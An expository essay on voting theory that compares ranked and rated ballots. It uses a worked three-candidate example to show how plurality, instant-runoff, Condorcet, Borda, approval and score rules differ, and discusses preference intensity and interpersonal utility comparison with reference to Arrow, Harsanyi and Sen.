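# Ranked and Rated Ballots: Lost Preference Intensity and the Apparent Viability of Candidates

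## Ballots, counting rules and kinds of preference

When more than two candidates run for an office, a voter usually has some opinion of each, and the form of the ballot limits how much of that opinion the voter can record. On a ranked (or ordinal) ballot, the voter lists the candidates in order of preference. On a rated (or cardinal) ballot, the voter judges each candidate separately on a scale, which may run from 0 to 5 or have only two levels, "approve" and "don't approve". Most American elections use neither and let the voter choose only one candidate.

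Both kinds of ballot have organised supporters in the United States, but ranked ballots have been adopted more widely. Alaska has used them in its general elections for state and congressional offices since 2022. Voters there rejected repeal by 743 votes in 2024 and again in November 2026, when the unofficial count was 53.52 percent against repeal and 46.48 percent for it (Percival, 2026, *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*). Fargo, North Dakota, began using approval voting, a rated ballot with two levels, in 2020, and St. Louis adopted a modified version in 2021.

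New America's *Why RCV beats approval voting*, which favours ranked ballots, says that supporters of ranked and approval voting both want to replace the choose-one ballot because it turns third-party candidates into spoilers, and that both reforms encourage a broader range of candidates. FairVote's *Ranked Choice Voting vs. Approval Voting*, a comparison by a group that campaigns for ranked ballots, objects that approval ballots don't let voters distinguish a favourite from a merely tolerable second choice. Hamlin's *How to Replace Our Broken Voting System* presents the case of the Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting. Hamlin argues that the usual count of ranked ballots uses only part of the data at any one point and so gives a poor picture of the support for third parties and independents, while approval totals show all of that support at once. Hamlin adds that approval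 voting would bring in candidates who now stay out of elections because they look unable to win.

The question is whether asking voters to rank candidates instead of rating them hides how much support the candidates have, and whether that affects who stands later. A candidate whose official figure is 3 percent may find it hard to raise money or to persuade anyone that another attempt is worth making. If a different ballot would have put the same candidate at 20 percent, the choice of ballot matters beyond that election. But the 20 percent might reflect lukewarm support, or prospective candidates might pay little attention to either figure.

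### What voters write and what officials do with it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* distinguishes ballots from voting methods. A ballot is the information a voter submits. A voting method, or counting rule, is a function that takes a complete set of ballots (a "profile") and returns a winner, or several if there is a tie. *Electoral System Design*, published by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that advises countries on elections, also lists the ballot structure and the electoral formula as separate parts of an electoral system.

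Americans often confuse the ballot with the counting rule, because "ranked choice voting" sounds like the name of a ballot but almost always means one particular way of counting it. Any ranked rule can use the same ranked ballots. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) describes how analysts tally the number of voters who gave each ranking, then apply whichever rule they choose to the tally. Officials could therefore fix a flaw in the counting rule without changing the ballot. A ballot that leaves out part of voters' preferences is a harder problem, since no rule can use information that voters never gave.

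A count can also ignore most of what voters write on their ballots. Plurality voting, applied to ranked ballots, uses only each voter's first choice. *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026) studies anchoring, a bias in which the order in which people see the alternatives affects how they rank them. It shows that the only rules immune to this bias are those that ignore every comparison below first place. The drawback is that those comparisons are the reason for using ranked ballots.

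### One hundred voters and their rankings

In this example, 100 voters rank three candidates, L, M and R, who can be pictured as left, middle and right. We assume for now that everyone ranks honestly.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | L | M | R |
| 35 | R | M | L |
| 25 | M | L | R |

Under plurality voting, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. If everyone names their first preference, L wins with 40 votes, against 35 for R and 25 for M. L wins because of vote splitting, which happens when voters who all prefer the same alternative to a candidate divide their votes and so let that candidate win. Here 60 of the 100 voters prefer M to L, but 35 of those 60 vote for R.

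Levin and Nalebuff (1995), in *An Introduction to Vote-Counting Schemes*, describe a purer case of vote splitting. In Maryland's 1966 Democratic primary for governor, two relatively liberal candidates took about 30 percent each, and George Mahoney, an ultraconservative, won with about 40 percent. He would very probably have lost to either of them alone. In the general election, enough Democrats crossed over to elect Spiro Agnew, a fairly obscure Republican who later became vice-president.

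Supporters of instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans call ranked choice voting, offer it as a remedy. Officials count the first preferences, and a candidate with more than half of them wins. Otherwise they eliminate the candidate with the fewest, move each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate listed on it, and count again. A ballot stops counting when it lists no remaining candidate. Alaska's 2026 Senate race, which included two men named Dan Sullivan, the incumbent senator and a retired teacher, shows why the transfers might matter. Percival notes that if a voter ranked the teacher first and the senator second, the vote could pass to the senator if the teacher was eliminated. On a choose-one ballot, it would have stayed with the teacher.

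In the example, no candidate starts with more than half of the first preferences. M has the fewest and is eliminated. All 25 of M's ballots pass to L, who beats R by 65 to 35. The count never uses the second preferences on the other 75 ballots, all of which are for M. Hamlin calls this the center-squeeze effect, and an article on ProMarket, a University of Chicago outlet, treats it as another case of vote splitting, this time among first choices. The result can still be defended on FairVote's view that a winner should have a strong base of first-choice support along with broad appeal. L has the largest base of the three and a comfortable majority in the final round, while M's base is a quarter of the electorate.

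A Condorcet winner, named after the 18th-century theorist the Marquis de Condorcet, is a candidate who would beat every rival in a two-candidate majority vote. A full ranking implies a voter's choice in every pairing, so no extra votes are needed. M beats L by 60 to 40 with support from M and R voters, and beats R by 65 to 35 with support from M and L voters. M is therefore the Condorcet winner, despite finishing last under plurality and being eliminated first under IRV. Some electorates have no Condorcet winner because majority preferences can form a cycle, in which most voters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A.

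Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a different use of the same rankings. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below, which with three candidates means two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. The example gives:

- M: 25 × 2 + 75 × 1 = 125
- L: 40 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 105
- R: 35 × 2 = 70

M wins again. Levin and Nalebuff give a way to check the arithmetic. Each Borda point represents one voter's preference for a candidate over one rival, so a candidate's Borda score equals their total head-to-head votes. M's 60 and 65 head-to-head votes add up to 125, M's Borda score.

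The Borda winner and the Condorcet winner can differ, however. In Levin and Nalebuff's example, also with 100 voters, candidate a beats both b and c by 51 to 49, while b beats c by 65 to 35. Candidate a is therefore the Condorcet winner, but b has the highest Borda score, with 114 to 102 for a and 84 for c. One can defend b because a's two victories are so narrow that a slightly different turnout might reverse them, or defend a because it beat every other candidate, which is what winning ordinarily means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this dispute, which Borda and Condorcet began, as unsettled.

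An example like the one with L, M and R, chosen because the rules disagree, is little evidence of how often they do. Levin and Nalebuff recounted the ballots from 30 British union elections, in which voters had ranked the candidates, under nine rules. In every election, seven of the nine, including the Borda count, picked the same winner. Plurality frequently picked someone else, and the single transferable vote, the family of counts that includes IRV, occasionally did. These results are reassuring about ranked rules in general, but less so about plurality and IRV, the two rules American voters are most likely to encounter. The rules may also agree more often in union elections than in a polarised contest for governor. Levin and Nalebuff expect the choice of rule to matter most when the electorate lacks a consensus.

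### Rated ballots and the missing information

The rankings in the table are not enough to determine who would win on a rated ballot. In approval voting, each voter marks any number of candidates and the most-marked candidate wins. Suppose every voter marks their favourite and nobody marks their last choice. R then gets 35 approvals. L gets 40 if M's supporters mark only M, and 65 if they all mark L as well. M could get as few as 25 or as many as 100, depending on where the L and R voters set their approval threshold, the level of liking above which a voter marks a candidate. A ranking omits this threshold and a set of approvals omits the order of the approved candidates, so neither ballot can be derived from the other.

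FairVote sees a serious weakness in letting voters set their own threshold for approval. One voter may approve only of candidates she actively likes and another of everyone he finds palatable, so the same mark means different things and the two voters have different amounts of influence on the result. Hamlin sees this freedom as the attraction, because a voter can support both a long shot and a frontrunner, and officials need only add up the marks.

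In score voting, also called range voting, each voter grades every candidate on a numerical scale and the highest total wins. Some versions use the average, which gives the same result when every voter grades every candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a ranking as a restricted form of grading, with exactly as many grades as candidates and no two candidates sharing a grade. Score voting drops both restrictions. A voter who thinks equally well of L and M can give both a 5, where a strict ranking would require putting one above the other. If the voter thinks L is far better than M, a wide gap between their grades can show that.

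### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists and philosophers use "utility" for a number that represents how good an outcome would be for a particular person, and they distinguish ordinal from cardinal utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the difference with someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Ordinal utilities are any numbers that respect this order, so 900, 2 and 1 work as well as 3, 2 and 1. Cardinal utilities also capture the relative size of the gaps, such as whether Bangkok is almost as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

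The standard method for measuring the gaps between a person's preferences uses lotteries. Frank Ramsey suggested it in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. An experimenter offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjusts the odds until the traveller has no preference. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The end points are arbitrary, as they are for temperature scales. Multiplying everything by 4 and adding 1 gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok is still three quarters of the way up. These numbers describe one person's preferences, and whether they can be compared with another person's is disputed.

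Even simple arithmetic, such as averaging, is not meaningful with ordinal utilities. If one pair of options has ordinal utilities 2 and 4 and a second pair has 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But the 5 means only "best of the four", so 10 would represent the same preferences, and the second pair would then have the higher average, 5 against 3.

The Borda count is a coherent way to count rankings, but its totals are not sums of utility, so they are not a reliable measure of how strongly voters feel. Moving from second place to first on a ballot earns a candidate one point, whether the voter much prefers that candidate or can hardly tell the two apart. Levin and Nalebuff observe that there is no reason to expect preferences to be so evenly spaced.

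Likewise, some of the 40 voters who rank L first, M second and R third may think M nearly as good as L, while others may think M only slightly better than R. Their ranked ballots are identical. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) proposes a ballot partway between ranked and rated, on which voters rank the candidates but can also mark a preference as much stronger than the others. For example, p ≫ b ≻ s puts p far ahead of b, and b somewhat ahead of s.

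## What a ranking records and what it leaves out

Rankings leave out strength of preference by design. In voting theory, a ballot such as "L, then M, then R" stands for a preference relation. Moulin's *Voting and Social Choice* says that such a relation "pointedly avoids any statement about the intensity" of the preferences in it. A ranking doesn't show the gap between two candidates, meaning how much more the voter wants one than the other, or a candidate's level, meaning whether the voter finds that person acceptable or only less bad than the rest.

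Suppose Ann would score three candidates 100, 90 and 75 out of 100, and Ben would score them 30, 20 and 5. Both put the candidates in the same order, with the same gaps of 10 and 15 points, but Ann would be content with any of the three and Ben with none of them. A ballot could therefore record the gaps between candidates and still miss how much a voter likes each one.

### Two sets of scores behind one set of rankings

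To see how much this might matter, suppose the 100 voters who ranked L, M and R also score each candidate from 0 to 100. They give 100 to their favourite and 0 to their last choice, and M's supporters give L 40. The 75 supporters of L and R all rank M second, so only their scores for M remain to be set. The table compares a case in which they feel warmly towards M with one in which they don't.

| Voters | Ranking | Warm scores (L, M, R) | Cold scores (L, M, R) |
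|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | L, M, R | 100, 80, 0 | 100, 10, 0 |
| 35 | R, M, L | 0, 80, 100 | 0, 10, 100 |
| 25 | M, L, R | 40, 100, 0 | 40, 100, 0 |
| Average | | 50, 85, 35 | 50, 32.5, 35 |

With the warm scores, M has by far the highest average, and if a score of 50 or more means approval, all 100 voters approve of M. With the cold scores, M has the lowest average and only M's 25 supporters approve. The averages and approvals for L and R (40 and 35 approvals, respectively) don't change. M's average passes L's once the other 75 voters' scores for M average more than about 33.

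Any ranked rule must elect the same candidate in both versions, because the rankings are the same. The Borda count elects M even in the version where three quarters of the voters barely prefer M to their last choice, and IRV elects L even in the version where everyone likes M. If the best candidate is the one with the highest average score, each of these rules elects the best candidate in only one version, and no ranked rule could do so in both.

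A supporter of Condorcet's approach needn't accept that standard. Sixty voters prefer M to L under both the cold and the warm scores. If elections are meant to find the candidate majorities prefer, the missing numbers are irrelevant. Averaging the scores also makes sense only if an 80 from one voter means the same as an 80 from another, which many economists deny.

Giving every favourite 100 and every last choice 0 also loses information. Rescaled this way, Ann's and Ben's scores both become 100, 60 and 0. This keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, but not how high or low the scores were. If 50 or more then counts as approval, the rescaled scores show only whether the middle candidate is closer to the voter's favourite or to the voter's last choice. On their original scores, Ann would approve of all three candidates and Ben of none, but on the rescaled scores each approves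 of two.

### Counting the possible ballots

Advocates of rated ballots often argue that ratings carry more information than rankings. One rough test is to count the different ballots a voter could cast. With m candidates, there are m! strict rankings, 2^m approval ballots (each candidate is either marked or not), and 6^m ballots with scores from 0 to 5.

| Candidates | Strict rankings | Approval ballots | Scores from 0 to 5 |
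|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 216 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 1,296 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 128 | 279,936 |
| 14 | 87 billion | 16,384 | 78 billion |

With four candidates, a voter can cast 24 different strict rankings but only 16 different approval ballots, and the gap grows quickly as candidates are added. Two of those 16, approving everyone and approving no one, can't affect who wins. An approval ballot doesn't record how a voter orders the candidates within the approved and unapproved groups, but it records where the voter divides them, which a ranking leaves out. Brams and Sanver (2006), in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, therefore treat approvals and rankings as different kinds of information.

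Whether the threshold is worth recording is disputed. Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, imagines 15 people choosing a drink. Six rank milk first, then wine, then beer. Five rank beer first, then wine, then milk, and four rank wine first, then beer, then milk. Depending on where they set their approval thresholds, wine could get between 4 and 15 approvals, and almost any finishing order is possible. Saari likens the results to a lottery, and approval voting to letting students decide how to grade their own exam answers.

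The lottery comparison treats the rankings as complete information about the 15 people. But the same rankings could come from a group in which everyone would happily drink wine or from one in which 11 people would rather go thirsty, and only approval ballots can distinguish the two. Saari's objection is stronger when, as FairVote fears, people who like wine equally well have different thresholds for approving it.

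There is a better case that the 0-to-5 ballot records more information. With four candidates, 360 of the 1,296 ways to fill it in give every candidate a different grade, so each of the 24 possible rankings can be expressed with 15 different sets of grades. The other 936 contain at least one tie. Many of these ties reflect voters' sincere views. Saari counts 13 ways to rank three candidates when ties are allowed, compared with six when they are not.

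A coarse rating scale can create ties. Suppose a voter would score three candidates 100, 95 and 0 on a 0-to-100 scale. On a 0-to-5 scale she can write 5, 5, 0, which erases a real preference, or 5, 4, 0, which makes a small gap look four times as large as it is. With seven candidates and six grades, at least two candidates have to share a grade. With 14 or more candidates, there are more possible strict rankings than possible score ballots on this scale.

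These counts measure how much a ballot can record. A voter who recognises two names on a list of 14 won't use much of that capacity, whether the ballot is ranked or rated.

### Inferring strength from the candidates in between

Some defenders of the Borda count argue that rankings do contain evidence of intensity, namely the number of candidates a voter places between two others. A voter who ranks x first and y fifth probably cares more about the difference between them than one who ranks x first and y second. Lagerspetz (2013), in *Intensity comparisons, the Borda rule and democratic theory*, describes how Saari formalized this idea in the 1990s as a condition that the group's ranking of two candidates should depend only on how each voter orders them and how many others the voter puts between them.

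Maskin (2024) proves the idea in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more candidates meets four apparently reasonable conditions. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's ranking of x and y to depend only on how each voter ranks x against y. Maskin argues that this condition, usually defended as protection against spoilers, is stricter than that purpose requires and also prevents a voting method from taking intensity of preference into account.

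In Maskin's example, 45 percent of voters rank x, then z, then y, and 55 percent rank y, then x, then z. With 100 voters, the Borda count gives x 145 points and y 110. If the 45 voters move z to the bottom, y leads by 155 to 145, even though nobody has changed their mind about x and y. This violates Arrow's independence condition. Maskin thinks the switch is reasonable, because z's place between x and y was a sign that the 45 voters cared a good deal about the difference between them.

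The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that before anyone knows who the candidates are, any set of three scores is equally likely to fall on them in any order. Take the scores 100, 80 and 0. The gap between x and y is 100 if z has the 80, 80 if z has the 100, and 20 if z has the 0. Whatever the three scores are, x and y are furthest apart when z has the middle one, so the average gap between them is larger when z is ranked in between. If scores are spread evenly at random from 0 to 100, the average gap is 50 with z in between and 25 otherwise. The Borda count has the same two-to-one ratio, since x and y differ by two points with z in between and by one point otherwise.

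Maskin therefore relaxes Arrow's condition so that the number of candidates ranked between two others may count in comparing those two. The Borda count is then the only continuous rule that meets the relaxed condition and five others, including equal treatment of voters and of candidates. The relaxed condition alone doesn't single out the Borda count, since a rule that copied one voter's ranking would also meet it. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) explores what other rules the condition might permit.

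The inference is a weak guide to a particular election. M stands between L and R on 75 ballots, which correctly suggests that those voters see a wide gap between L and R. But the warm and cold scores differ in the gap between M and each voter's favourite, and no candidate is ranked between those two. The Borda count awards one point for that gap in both versions, so M's total stays at 125. Maskin's argument concerns what to expect before the candidates are known, so it supports adopting the Borda count for elections in general, but it doesn't justify inferring intensity from the results of a single election.

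The philosopher Michael Dummett gave a different reason for the equal steps. He argued that some gaps are large and some are small, but no general rule identifies which, so it is reasonable to treat them all as equal. Lagerspetz replies that any such assumption is ad hoc, and that a majority might regard every option except its favourite as a catastrophe. Dummett himself later proposed a version for ranking parties that awards six, two and one points. Applied to the 100 voters, it gives L 325, M 300 and R 275. The winner changes from M to L because the points reflect a different guess about the gaps.

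A more damaging problem is that adding candidates can distort the measure. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, shows that the Borda count can be made to elect any candidate unless every voter prefers a particular rival. This only requires adding enough suitably chosen candidates, each of whom all voters rank below a particular existing candidate.

R finished last with 70 points, and 65 of the 100 voters rank R at the bottom. R needs two extra candidates to win. Suppose R's allies nominate two weaker copies of R, and every voter ranks both directly below R. R's supporters now rank both copies between R and M. The new totals are R 270, M 255 and L 235, although no voter has changed their opinion of L, M or R. Maskin proves that the relaxed condition rules out spoilers, but counts as spoilers only candidates who take first-place votes, and the two copies take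 none.

Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, quotes Dummett's answer to this objection with some sympathy. The Borda count is "a rough means of weighting preferences", and it becomes less rough as the number of options grows. New options ought to change the result because they improve the measurement. Calling this a fatal defect assumes that majority preferences should decide, which is the point in dispute.

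That is a good reply if the newcomers are spread across the range of opinion, like finer marks on a ruler, but the copies of R are all at one end. Nehring doubts that anything material changes when such candidates enter, and proposes weighting each head-to-head comparison by the rival's share of first preferences. Nobody ranks the copies first, so they get zero weight and M wins again. This weighting gives up the principle that every candidate in between counts equally.

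Something similar happened in Kiribati in 1991, when the legislature selected the presidential candidates. Lagerspetz, drawing on Reilly's *Social Choice in the South Seas*, reports that members ranked four of eight names under a form of the Borda count, and that two of the eight were dummy candidates. By ranking the dummies, members avoided giving points to their favourite's serious challengers, and two of the most popular candidates failed to reach the ballot. One case in a small legislature can't show how often voters at large would manage this, though the members evidently found it easy enough.

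### Candidates left off the ranking

So far every voter has ranked every candidate. Real voters often stop early, and a blank can mean several things. The voter may dislike all the unranked candidates equally, may never have heard of them, or may have lost patience.

Officials using a points rule have to decide how to score unranked candidates, and their decision can change the result. With complete rankings, M won the Borda count by 125 to 105. Suppose instead that the 40 supporters of L write only "L". If unranked candidates get nothing, L wins by 105 to 85. If M and R split the point that each of these voters didn't award, L and M tie on 105. Officials could require complete rankings, but Lagerspetz warns that people who can't rank everyone may fill in the rest at random, and that their guesses could settle the result.

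Another approach is to treat unranked candidates as disapproved. Brams and Sanver trace this to the Bucklin system, an older method of counting ranked ballots that adds lower choices in stages until someone has a majority. An incomplete ranking then shows which candidates a voter approves of as well as their order, provided that voters know the convention and rank only the candidates they approve of.

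### Rankings with something added

Brams and Sanver build two systems on that idea. In one of them, fallback voting, people rank only the candidates they approve of. Officials count first choices, then add second choices, and so on until at least one candidate has a majority. If several reach a majority at the same stage, the one with the most support wins. If no candidate ever reaches a majority, the most approved candidate wins.

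In preference approval voting, people rank all the candidates and draw a line between the acceptable ones and the unacceptable ones. With four candidates the line can go in five places, so there are 120 possible ballots instead of 24. If no more than one candidate has majority approval, the most approved candidate wins. If several do, the winner is the one that majorities prefer to each of the others. If those majority preferences form a cycle, the most approved candidate wins.

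Both systems give different results for the warm and cold scores, again with 50 as the approval threshold. With the warm scores, M wins as the only candidate with majority approval. With the cold scores, nobody has a majority and L wins with 40 approvals. The rankings can also make the most approved candidate lose. In one of Brams and Sanver's examples, two voters rank a, then b, then c and approve of a and b, while a third ranks b, then c, then a and approves of b and c. All three approve of b, but a wins because two of them prefer a to b and also approve of a. Brams and Sanver consider this a virtue, since the most approved candidate may only be the least offensive one.

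The line shows whether a candidate is above a certain level, but not how far apart the candidates are, so candidates scored 51 and 99 both simply appear above it. To record these gaps, other researchers have added marks for strong preferences. *Ordinal Ranking with Intensity of Preference*, a 1985 article by Cook and Kress, describes a committee of ten in which six members think candidate A is slightly better than candidate B, and four think B is much better than A. The rankings would be the same if the six felt strongly and the four only slightly. Cook and Kress argue that the committee should reach a different collective ranking in each situation.

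Kahng, Latifian and Shah revived the idea in 2023 with a ballot on which voters mark strong preferences with ≫. With four candidates there are three places for a mark, so there are 192 possible ballots. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* illustrates the need for the mark with a group ordering food. Alice mildly prefers pizza to steak and steak to a burger. Bob, a vegetarian who can eat only the pizza, might submit the same ranking.

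If a gap of 50 points or more counts as strong, L's supporters would write L ≻ M ≫ R with the warm scores and L ≫ M ≻ R with the cold ones. These rankings distinguish the two versions, but they don't distinguish Ann from Ben, whose gaps are identical.

Researchers define a "strong" preference in different ways. In *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, candidates and voters have positions in a space, and a preference is strong if the distance to the preferred candidate is less than a set fraction of the distance to the next one. If that fraction is one half, a voter who is 10 units from one candidate and 25 from another has a strong preference, but a voter at 60 and 75 does not. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) calls a preference strong when the difference in utility passes a fixed threshold. If utility falls linearly with distance, this definition treats the two voters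 alike, because each is 15 units closer to the preferred candidate.

A missing mark is ambiguous too. If voters mark every strong preference they have, an unmarked pair must be close, which makes the theory more useful. If marking is optional, a missing mark gives no information. Public elections would probably be more like the optional case, since officials have no way to check whether voters marked every strong preference.

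The argument for marks over scores is that marks are easier for voters to give. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* says that people find it hard to report numerical values, and notes that many existing datasets already record strong and weak preferences. Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, avoids thresholds by having people rank the gaps between options. An L supporter with the warm scores would report that the gap between L and M is smaller than the gap between M and R, without saying by how much. Gerasimou developed this method for assigning items to people, and it could become laborious in an election with many candidates, because even four candidates form six pairs to compare.

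In *Cardinal-weighted pairwise comparison*, Green-Armytage has voters rank all the candidates and score each from 0 to 100. The rankings decide who beats whom, and the scores matter only if the majorities form a cycle. In the paper's example, 100 voters prefer Right to LeftB by 52 to 48, LeftA to Right by 51 to 49, and LeftB to LeftA by 53 to 47. Discarding the narrowest victory would elect Right. Green-Armytage instead weighs each victory by adding up the gaps between the two candidates' scores on the ballots that rank the winner higher. The totals are 4,740 for Right over LeftB, 4,640 for LeftA over Right and 620 for LeftB over LeftA, which is low because most voters score the two Left candidates almost equally. Discarding that last victory elects LeftA. The example with L, M and R has no cycle, so M wins under both the cold and the warm scores.

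## Whether strength of preference can be compared between voters

Score voting and Green-Armytage's method both add up numbers from different voters, although many economists deny that strength of preference can be compared between people. If they are right, ranked ballots leave out strength of preference without losing anything a group could use to make a decision.

### The ordinalist argument

Economists call this view ordinalism. The argument for it has three steps:

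1. People's choices reveal the order of their preferences, but not their strength.
2. Even if we could measure the strength of one person's preferences, no observation would supply a common unit for comparing them with someone else's.
3. A sum of numbers without a common unit is meaningless, so a collective choice should use only the order.

Doubt about a common unit for comparing people's feelings goes back at least to the economist William Stanley Jevons in the 1870s. In a passage quoted by Levy and Peart (2016), Jevons supposes that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another. If the ratio were the same for every kind of feeling, he says, nobody could ever detect the difference.

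The cold scores from the previous section, in which three quarters of the voters barely prefer M to their last choice, show how rescaling some voters' scores could change the winner. The totals are 5,000 for L, 3,500 for R and 3,250 for M, so L wins. If we double every score from R's 35 supporters, R wins with 7,000. If we instead triple every score from M's 25 supporters, M wins with 8,250. Neither change alters any voter's ranking or the relative sizes of the gaps between that voter's scores. According to ordinalists, no fact about the voters makes any one of these three versions correct.

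Lionel Robbins made the argument influential among economists in 1932, when logical positivism was at its height. The positivists held that a statement has meaning only if observation can verify it, perhaps with the help of deductive reasoning. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) finds the same attitude in Paul Samuelson, who wrote in 1947 that every assumption "either places restrictions on our empirical data or is meaningless".

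Kenneth Arrow brought the argument into the theory of voting in 1951, writing that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow's case rests on the lack of a common unit. People's preferences may well differ in strength, and that strength may be measurable, but nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh an opposite preference in someone else.

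Robbins (1997), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reprinted comment from 1938, calls the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". He thought that one ethical assumption, that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, would be enough to permit comparisons, and that democrats would accept it even though economics couldn't establish it. *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* objects that the phrase "equal capacity for satisfaction" is hard to make sense of. Still, Robbins's position allows a society to treat its voters' scales as equal by convention, without claiming to have measured their feelings.

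### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's theorem concerns procedures that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking. The earlier count of four conditions took it for granted that the result is a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this separately, which makes five:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every combination of rankings, including rankings with ties.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
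- Weak Pareto: if every voter prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every voter ranks x against y the same way in two sets of ballots, the collective ranking of x against y is the same for both.

Arrow's theorem states that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two candidates. Pairwise majority voting violates only social ordering, because it can produce a cycle, and the Borda count violates only independence.

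The theorem shows that every procedure can fail, but not how often. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences never form a cycle if the number of voters is odd and the candidates can be placed on a single left-right line so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite position. The rankings of L, M and R fit such a line.

In 1982, the political scientist William Riker drew a much broader conclusion from Arrow's theorem, that elections have no coherent "will of the people" to discover. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen instead attributed the result to a shortage of information, since Arrow had allowed procedures to use only rankings.

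### What lotteries can measure

Choices reveal more than order when they include lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method works for candidates as well as holidays. Suppose we offer each of L's 40 supporters either M for certain or a coin toss between L and R. With the warm scores, M is worth 80 to them and the coin toss is worth 50, so they take M. With the cold scores, M is worth only 10, so they take the coin toss. They choose differently even though they rank the candidates the same way in both cases.

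*Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) gives the general test for strength of preference. A person gains more from replacing B with A than from replacing D with C exactly when they prefer an even chance of A or D to an even chance of C or B. Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls objected that such choices only express attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance. A cautious voter might choose a guaranteed M over a gamble because they dislike risk, even if they do not like M much.

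In 1955 Harsanyi used lotteries to argue that society should add up people's utilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the three premises of this aggregation theorem:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory, so that a lottery's value is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The overall ranking, which orders lotteries from better to worse for everyone together, obeys the same theory.
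- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The overall ranking therefore orders outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Roughly, the third premise makes overall value depend only on individual utilities, the first two require overall value to average over probabilities as those utilities do, and only a weighted sum meets both conditions.

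The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling the scores of R's supporters produces a weighted sum that fits the premises, and so does tripling the scores of M's supporters. Any claim that one set of weights is right needs support from outside the theorem.

In 1967 Peter Diamond disputed Harsanyi's premise that expected utility theory applies to society. If two people have an equal claim to something that only one can have, tossing a coin seems fairer than giving it to one of them, but a weighted sum that counts them equally gives both options the same value. Sen and the economist John Weymark accept the mathematics for the sake of argument but deny that it supports utilitarianism, because the numbers that predict a person's choices between lotteries may not measure that person's well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to one definite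 numerical scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to use lotteries to make the idea precise. This reply concerns the scale for one person and doesn't provide a common unit for several.

Harsanyi defends a common unit for comparing people's satisfactions with an everyday example, in which someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert asks which friend would enjoy it most. People's satisfactions differ because of their genes, education and experience, but the psychological laws connecting these causes to satisfaction are presumably the same for everyone. A comparison between two people is therefore an estimate of a matter of fact, and it is meaningful even though it will often be wrong. Harsanyi admits that some cases are harder, such as admirers of an esoteric form of abstract art whose claimed delight an outsider can't assess.

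Some voters' preferences are easier to compare than others. Most people can form some idea of what it would mean for a family to lose its health insurance, but the strength of someone's devotion to a party may be as hard to judge from outside as a love of abstract art.

### Which comparisons each rule needs

In 1970 Sen replaced the rankings in Arrow's framework with numerical welfare functions and worked out which comparisons different rules require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the results. Arrow's impossibility remains if we know the relative sizes of each person's welfare gaps between options but can't compare people, so using lotteries to measure those gaps isn't enough to avoid it. The impossibility disappears if we can make any one of three comparisons between people: whether one person is better off than another, whether one person gains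 more than another loses, or whether each person is above or below a line that means the same for everyone.

The table applies four rules to the two sets of scores, assuming the scores are utilities on a common scale. The line is at 50.

| Rule | What must be comparable between voters | Winner with warm scores | Winner with cold scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority preference in each pair | Nothing | M | M |
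| Highest total utility | Gains and losses | M | L |
| Best result for the worst-off voter | Levels of welfare | M | M |
| Fewest voters below the line | The line | M | L |

If all voters set their approval thresholds at the line, approval voting elects the candidate who leaves the fewest voters below it. So approval voting needs a weaker kind of comparison between voters than score voting does. How far above the line a voter is doesn't matter, but the line has to be in the same place for everyone, and FairVote doubts that it is.

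Sen was thinking mainly of a planner who has to judge which policy is best for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Arrow's restriction to rankings is easier to defend in elections, where officials may be unable to obtain anything more. Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that comparing utilities is legitimate in voting theory too. The two positions are compatible, because a researcher can assume comparable utilities to judge a voting rule even if officials never collect them. Research on distortion, the worst-case loss of utility from a voting rule, depends on this assumption.

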